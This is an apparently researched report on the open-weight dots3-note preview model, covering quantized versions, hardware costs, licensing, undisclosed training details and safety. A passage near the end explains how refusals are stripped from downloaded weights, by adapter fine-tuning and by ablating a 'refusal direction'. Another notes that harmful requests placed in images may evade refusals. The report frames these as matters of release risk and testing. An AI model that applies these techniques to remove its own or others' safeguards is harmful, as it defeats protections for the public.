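JANGQ-AI's figure of 7.9 GB is also close to a best case. At that rate, 1 GiB of cache can hold about 70,000 tokens, but it held only 2,220 in vLLM-Ascend's audio set-up on Huawei's chips. That set-up's limit of 4,096 tokens per conversation may distort the count, but the gap is so large that the software must be storing the cache much less compactly. For anyone who needs the whole window, it is worth testing with a real document of that length before buying hardware.

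### Faster answers and text-only loading

Drafting tokens with the multi-token prediction layer can cut the time per output token by more than half, according to dots studio. If a token normally takes 40 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens could take under 20 seconds instead of 40. The time to read the prompt stays the same. The layer uses only 1 to 2 GB of memory.

The gain from drafting is usually largest when a server has few users. A busy server already processes many tokens in each pass, so checking drafts takes computing capacity from other users' requests. vLLM advises operators to measure the speed with and without drafting on the kind of text they use.

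In the only outside measurement of drafting, JANGQ-AI raised the speed on two desktop machines from about 14 to 24–25 tokens per second. The faster set-up also used CUDA graphs, which reduce the delay in starting each calculation on the GPU. JANGQ-AI says CUDA graphs made the model 1.8 to 2 times as fast, which would account for the whole gain, so the measurement does not show how much drafting helps.

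A server that handles only text can leave out the encoders. They take about 15.6 GB, or 5 per cent of the FP8 checkpoint, but the saving is much larger if every chip holds its own copy. vLLM-Ascend measured this on a Huawei server with 16 chips of 64 GB each:

| What the server accepts | Weights per chip | Extra memory on all 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 36.26 GB | None |
| Text and audio | 37.88 GB | 26 GB |
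| Text and images | About 48.8 GB | 200 GB |

The chips hold a total of 580 GB when running text alone, so the guide evidently uses the BF16 weights. Adding images takes up a fifth of the machine's 1,024 GB, although the vision encoder is only about 14 GB. The same files work in every case, but the operator has to restart the server to switch.

### Compressed versions

JANGQ-AI's two versions save memory mainly by compressing the routed experts, which hold 94 per cent of all the parameters.

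| Version | Bits per parameter in the routed experts | Size | Suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 577 GB | Eight 141 GB GPUs |
| FP8 | 8 | 299 GB | Eight 80 GB GPUs |
| NVFP4 | About 4.5 | About 187 GB | Two DGX Spark machines |
| JANG | About 2, more for some experts | 102 GB | A Mac with 128 GB |

NVFP4 is NVIDIA's four-bit number format. Each group of 16 parameters shares an eight-bit scaling factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per parameter. JANGQ-AI converted only the routed experts and left everything else in BF16: attention, the shared experts, the routers, the first layer, the drafting layer and both encoders. The routed experts should take about 153 GB and the rest 33 GB, a total of 186 GB or 173 GiB. JANGQ-AI's figure of "174 GB" is therefore probably in GiB, and the table converts it.

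This version runs on two DGX Sparks, small NVIDIA desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each. It generates 24 to 25 tokens per second, which is comfortable for reading along, but an agent that produces 100,000 tokens would need more than an hour just to write them. In JANGQ-AI's longest test conversation, the model still gave coherent answers at 428,671 tokens, when the cache was full. Images, video and audio also worked.

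JANGQ-AI has not published a measurement of how much quality the NVFP4 version loses. Its model card says that compressing the experts does not affect multimodal quality, because the encoders are unchanged. But unchanged encoders don't guarantee this, since the language model uses its compressed experts to process the encoders' output and generate the answer.

JANG, the version for Apple computers, is compressed much further. It keeps attention, the shared experts and the vocabulary tables at 8 bits, but stores most routed experts at about 2 bits. JANGQ-AI tested the experts individually and gave more bits to those where the extra bits helped most.

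Here JANGQ-AI did measure the loss, by comparing the compressed model with the FP8 checkpoint on text that it had not used for the compression. The two models agreed on the most likely next token 79.2 per cent of the time. A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

$$D = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the FP8 model's probability for token $x$, and $q(x)$ is the compressed model's. Identical models would score 0. The average was 0.346, which means the compressed model typically gives the FP8 model's tokens about 71 per cent of the probability that the FP8 model gives them.

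This is a substantial change. A different token is not always a mistake, because "big" may do as well as "large", but one wrong character in a program or a tool call can make a step fail. JANGQ-AI compares its results with a very low baseline, a deliberately broken model cut down to four layers, which agreed with the original only 0.015 per cent of the time. Scores on a programming or agent benchmark before and after compression would be more useful, but JANGQ-AI reports only four short text tests and three with images, video and sound, all of which the model passed.

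When JANGQ-AI published the Mac version, no released program could run it. Support was due in version 0.24 of the program vMLX. Texts of more than about 2,000 tokens did not work yet. JANGQ-AI thought 35 tokens per second was plausible on Apple's M5 Max chip, but did not present this as a measured speed.

### Software and chips

In August, only vLLM among the three main programs for running such models had built-in support for the preview, and users had to install a development version. The stable release v0.29.0 has since added speed improvements for the model and its encoders, so an ordinary installation should now be enough.

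The code needed for the other two, SGLang and Hugging Face's Transformers library, was still under review in August. SGLang's guide still described its support as a pending change in November, though a ready-made software image includes it. There is no clear sign that Transformers has merged its version. The delay matters less for Transformers, since dots studio recommends the other two programs for a server with several GPUs. llama.cpp, a program popular for running models at home, has also added support, including for images and sound.

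The choice of GPU can also be a problem. SGLang's guide covers only NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, and not the newer Blackwell chips. It also marks its H200 recipes as unverified. On the DGX Spark, which uses a Blackwell chip, JANGQ-AI had to replace parts of vLLM that crashed or produced wrong results.

Huawei's announcement of 15 August covered its Atlas 800 A3 and Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD systems, 每日经济新闻 reported. The model runs on them, but vLLM-Ascend's guide sets the context to 32,768 tokens for text and images, a sixteenth of the model's window, and to 4,096 for audio. The guide has no recipe for video and turns off token drafting for images. Huawei support is still useful for a Chinese company that can't buy NVIDIA's best chips, but 32,768 tokens is very little for an agent meant to plan a wedding over several months.

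### Using it without a server

The easiest way to try the preview has been through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *Dots3-Note Preview (free)* describes a free route that limits how many requests a user can make. One company, AtlasCloud, runs the model for this route, at about 41 tokens per second. The route accepts up to 512,000 tokens of text and images, but not the audio or video that the model also accepts.

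Enterprise DNA's *Dots3-Note Preview (free)*, an entry in an automated directory, lists 31 December 2026 as the free route's expiry date. The route last appeared in the directory's checks on 24 November and was missing from the next one. That may have been a temporary fault, but the route is still a poor basis for a product.

A paid replacement is hard to find. modelcompare.dev's *Dots3-Note Preview* lists a route through another service, NanoGPT, dated 15 August and not labelled free, but its price is unclear. No published price has turned up for the preview on dots studio's own platform, dots.ai, either.

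Renting a server makes sense only for people who can keep it busy. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU per hour, eight GPUs cost $24 an hour, or about $17,000 a month. One person generating 41 tokens per second would pay roughly $160 per million tokens. If the same server could generate 20 tokens per second for each of 100 people, the cost would fall to about $3.30 per million.

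## How open is the release, and what is undisclosed?

Anyone may run, change and sell dots3-note preview, but dots studio has published very little about how it made the model. It has released the weights and the code that defines the network, but not the training data, the training code or the amount of computing used. It has also not released the base model, the version before training to follow instructions and work as an agent. A promised technical report does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, and neither the model card nor the press release mentions any safety testing.

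### What the licence allows

According to dots studio, the Apache 2.0 licence covers the weights and the modelling code. The studio names no other part of the project as covered. Programs needed to run the model, such as vLLM, have their own licences. Apache 2.0 lets people use the model for any purpose, including a commercial one, and share original or modified copies without asking permission or paying.

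Anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright notices. They do not have to publish their changes, so a travel agency could train the model on its customer records and keep the result private. They can also attach conditions to their own version. Anyone can download the original for free, but people who want *dots3-note-preview — JANG*, the compressed version for Macs, must request access, and its developer reviews each request by hand.

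The licence also lets people use any rednote patent that they would necessarily infringe by using the published model. A user who sues anyone, claiming that the model infringes a patent, loses this permission. The permission probably would not help another lab that copied the TEMPO training method, if rednote had patented it, because running the published model does not involve TEMPO. The MIT licence, another common choice for open-weight models, has no explicit patent clause.

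The licence gives no right to use rednote's trademarks. It also excludes warranties and most liability, so a company can't expect compensation from rednote if an agent built on the model makes a mistake.

### What the lab has kept to itself

The lab's own dots.llm1 is a useful comparison, because it shows how much more the same company disclosed a year earlier:

| | dots.llm1 (June 2025) | dots3-note preview (August 2026) |
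|---|---|---|
| Finished model | Public | Public |
| Base model | Public | Not public |
| Checkpoints from during training | One for every trillion tokens | None |
| Amount of training text | 11.2 trillion tokens | Undisclosed |
| Training data | Described, but not public | Hardly described, not public |
| Training cost | In the technical report | Undisclosed |
| Full training code | Not public | Not public |
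| Technical report | Published in June 2025 | Promised, apparently still missing |

dots studio has not released the thousands of environments in which the preview practised long tasks, or the harness from the Olympiad, though it did disclose those for its benchmark scores.

Companies often prefer to start from a base model when training a model for a special purpose. Researchers can also compare the base model with the finished one to see what later training changed. dots studio's *dots.llm1.base* allows this comparison for the older model. Outsiders can observe that the preview refuses a request or takes notes during a game, but they cannot check whether it did so before reinforcement learning.

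The *dots.llm1 Technical Report* (2025) describes the older model's training in some detail. The training text was half Chinese and half English, and none of it was synthetic (written by other models). The lab trained one small model to remove menus and other clutter from web pages line by line. Another sorted pages into 200 categories so the lab could include more encyclopedia entries and popular science and fewer novels and product descriptions.

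Training began with 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. Over the next trillion, the lab gradually lowered the rate and raised the share of knowledge and reasoning material to 90 per cent. A final 200 billion tokens contained more code and mathematics. The lab then extended the context window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens using another 128 billion tokens, and taught the model to follow instructions using 400,000 selected examples.

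Another lab could not recreate dots.llm1 from this description without the same web pages. But it could copy the schedule, and a researcher who found dots.llm1 weak at fiction would have a likely explanation.

### How much computing did the preview need?

A rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of the arithmetic in a model's main training:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For dots.llm1, $6ND$ is 6 × 14 billion × 11.2 trillion, or about 9 × 10²³ operations, where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.

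The preview has 16 billion active parameters, but the number of training tokens, $D$, is unknown. If dots studio used 11.2 trillion tokens again, training would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Xiaomi used 48 trillion for MiMo-V2.5, a multimodal model of similar size, as The Standard's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.5 Pro model under MIT license, topping benchmarks* reports. With that many tokens, the preview would have needed about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Neither estimate includes reinforcement learning on attempts that last ten hours, which could be a large part of the total.

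This makes the preview's good results hard to explain. A lab that wants to match a high ARC-AGI-2 score can't easily tell whether it came from a better method or just from much more training. A company can disclose its token count without giving away its data, as Xiaomi did.

### Whose data?

Neither the model card nor the press release says whether dots studio trained the preview on posts by rednote's users. Posts about renovations, trips and weddings would be an obvious source for a lab that wants its models to help with everyday life, and the photos and videos would suit a multimodal model. Users may reasonably want to know whether the lab used their posts.

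Few labs publish their main training data, since it usually contains copyrighted and personal material and competitors could use it, but rednote does publish some data. *小红书开源全自动 3D 数据合成框架 3DCodeFactory* (杨, 2026) reported on 26 November that the company had released a system for creating training tasks in which an agent builds 3D scenes by writing code. The company also released 5,045 of these tasks with recordings of agents completing them, totaling 5.52 billion tokens. After one pass through this data, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters did better overall than the largest model in its series, which has 2.4 trillion.

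This data is valuable for training agents, so rednote evidently doesn't treat all such material as a trade secret. The 3D tasks are synthetic, which makes them easier to publish than users' photos. If the preview's environments are also synthetic, as they may be, the lab could choose to release them.

### How an openness index would rate it

The European Open Source AI Index rates models on 14 criteria, including access to the data, weights and training code, the quality of the documentation, and the licence. Its June 2025 entry for the older model, dots.llm1, gives at least partial credit on six: base weights, final weights, a technical report, a model card, online access and the licence. The index found no documented data sources, training code, description of the hardware, peer-reviewed paper, datasheet or software package.

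That may be a little harsh. The technical report explains how the lab cleaned its data, and part of the training software is available because the lab worked with NVIDIA to add it to Megatron-Core, a public program for training large models. But the index requires the sources of the data, which the description of the cleaning does not include.

dots3-note preview would get at least partial credit on about four of the same criteria: the final weights, the model card, online access and the licence. It would lose the points for the base model and the technical report. The newer model is therefore less open than the older one, although anyone can use both commercially.

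### The missing technical report

On 17 August, dots studio listed its full report on the architecture, training and evaluation as "coming soon". The report was due within a week of the release, and by early December it was apparently about 15 weeks overdue.

The lab has published technical reports on other models. The paper on dots.llm1 was already available when Deccan Herald covered the model, and *dots.tts Technical Report* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2026) described the lab's speech model in the month of its release. dots studio may be waiting for the full version of dots3-note so that one report can cover both, or the October reorganisation may have delayed the report. It may also have decided to keep TEMPO secret. Until the report appears, the number of training tokens, the data sources and the details of TEMPO remain unknown.

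### What is known about safety

The model card lists the tasks dots studio optimised the preview for, but not the requests it should refuse. It describes no filtering of the training data and no testing for misuse or dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. rednote's press release doesn't cover these subjects either. The lab may have done such testing or filtering without publishing it.

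dots studio was more forthcoming about some of its earlier models. For dots.llm1, it excluded websites that were likely to contain unsafe content or a lot of personal information, as well as sites that a safety classifier had flagged, according to the *dots.llm1 Technical Report*. It may well have used the same filters for the preview's text, but images, sound and video would need filters of their own.

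The card for dots studio's speech model, *dots.tts-base*, lists more errors in languages such as Arabic and Hindi. A copy of the model on Hugging Face carries a warning against using it for impersonation, fraud or disinformation. Apache 2.0 does not forbid any particular use, so the warning is not a license condition. The preview's card has no comparable warning or list of weaknesses, though the preview can do far more than a speech model.

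Anyone with a suitable server can test which requests the preview refuses. A thorough test would run the model with its reasoning mode on and off, because it may behave differently in each. It would also put harmful requests into pictures and recordings, since a model that refuses a typed request may comply when the same words appear in a photograph. Agents need further tests, such as how they react to a fraudulent email like the one in VibeLifeBench.

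### What changes once the weights are public

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can correct it, watch for misuse and close a customer's account. The company may notice if someone uses the model to write thousands of messages from fake landlords, but nobody can if the fraudster runs a downloaded copy.

dots studio also cannot recall the model. Hugging Face had counted 393 downloads of the larger checkpoint by 17 August, van Weelie found the same files on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, and JANGQ-AI's compressed version was online by the next day. If the lab discovered a serious problem, it could publish a corrected model, but it could not make anyone install it.

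People can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Models learn to refuse requests, and further training on examples of compliance can undo this. Ordinary training of all 280 billion parameters needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 4.5 terabytes in total, which would fill 56 GPUs with 80 GB each. But a common shortcut leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Eight H200 GPUs would probably be enough, and at $3 per GPU per hour they would cost less than $600 a day.

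Another method needs no such training. It compares a model's internal vectors for requests that it refuses and requests that it answers, and takes the average difference as a "refusal direction" $r$, scaled to length 1. It then removes that direction from each vector $h$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

This has greatly reduced refusals in a number of open-weight models, often with little damage to their other abilities. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because a model that never learned a dangerous procedure has to be trained on it. Knowing what the lab left out of the data is therefore especially useful for an open-weight model, but dots studio has not disclosed this.

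The harm the release can do also depends on what people could already download. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that is stronger at programming and tool use, was already available, so someone looking for a model to misuse probably gained little from this one. That argument is good for this release but weaker for releases in general, since every lab can cite the others' models while the best available model keeps improving. It also assumes that the preview has no unusual dangerous ability, which general benchmarks are poor at detecting.

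### The case for publishing

rednote says that it published the weights to share its latest technical thinking and encourage others to work on long everyday tasks. The dots.llm1 paper made a broader case: open checkpoints would give researchers insight into how large models learn, speed up innovation and help open models catch up with closed ones.

The strongest of these reasons is that the weights allow outside study. Researchers, including those who work on safety, can examine the network's internal vectors, switch parts of it off and publish what they find without asking dots studio. They can also test the same version years later, while a company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. But they can learn less from the preview than from dots.llm1, because they have no base model or earlier checkpoints to compare it with. Someone who wants to misuse the model doesn't need either.

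Users also gain control over their data. An assistant that plans a family's trip may handle passports, medical needs and bank details, and a clinic or law firm may not be allowed to send such documents to another company. An organization that runs the preview on its own server can keep its documents in-house. Most people can't afford such a server and will use a copy hosted by another company, which they can choose but still have to trust.

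Because the weights are public, any company may host the preview and compete with dots studio, so customers don't depend on the lab's prices or on its decision to keep the model available. A start-up can build a product on it without fear that the lab will withdraw the licence. So far, though, few companies have offered to host it.
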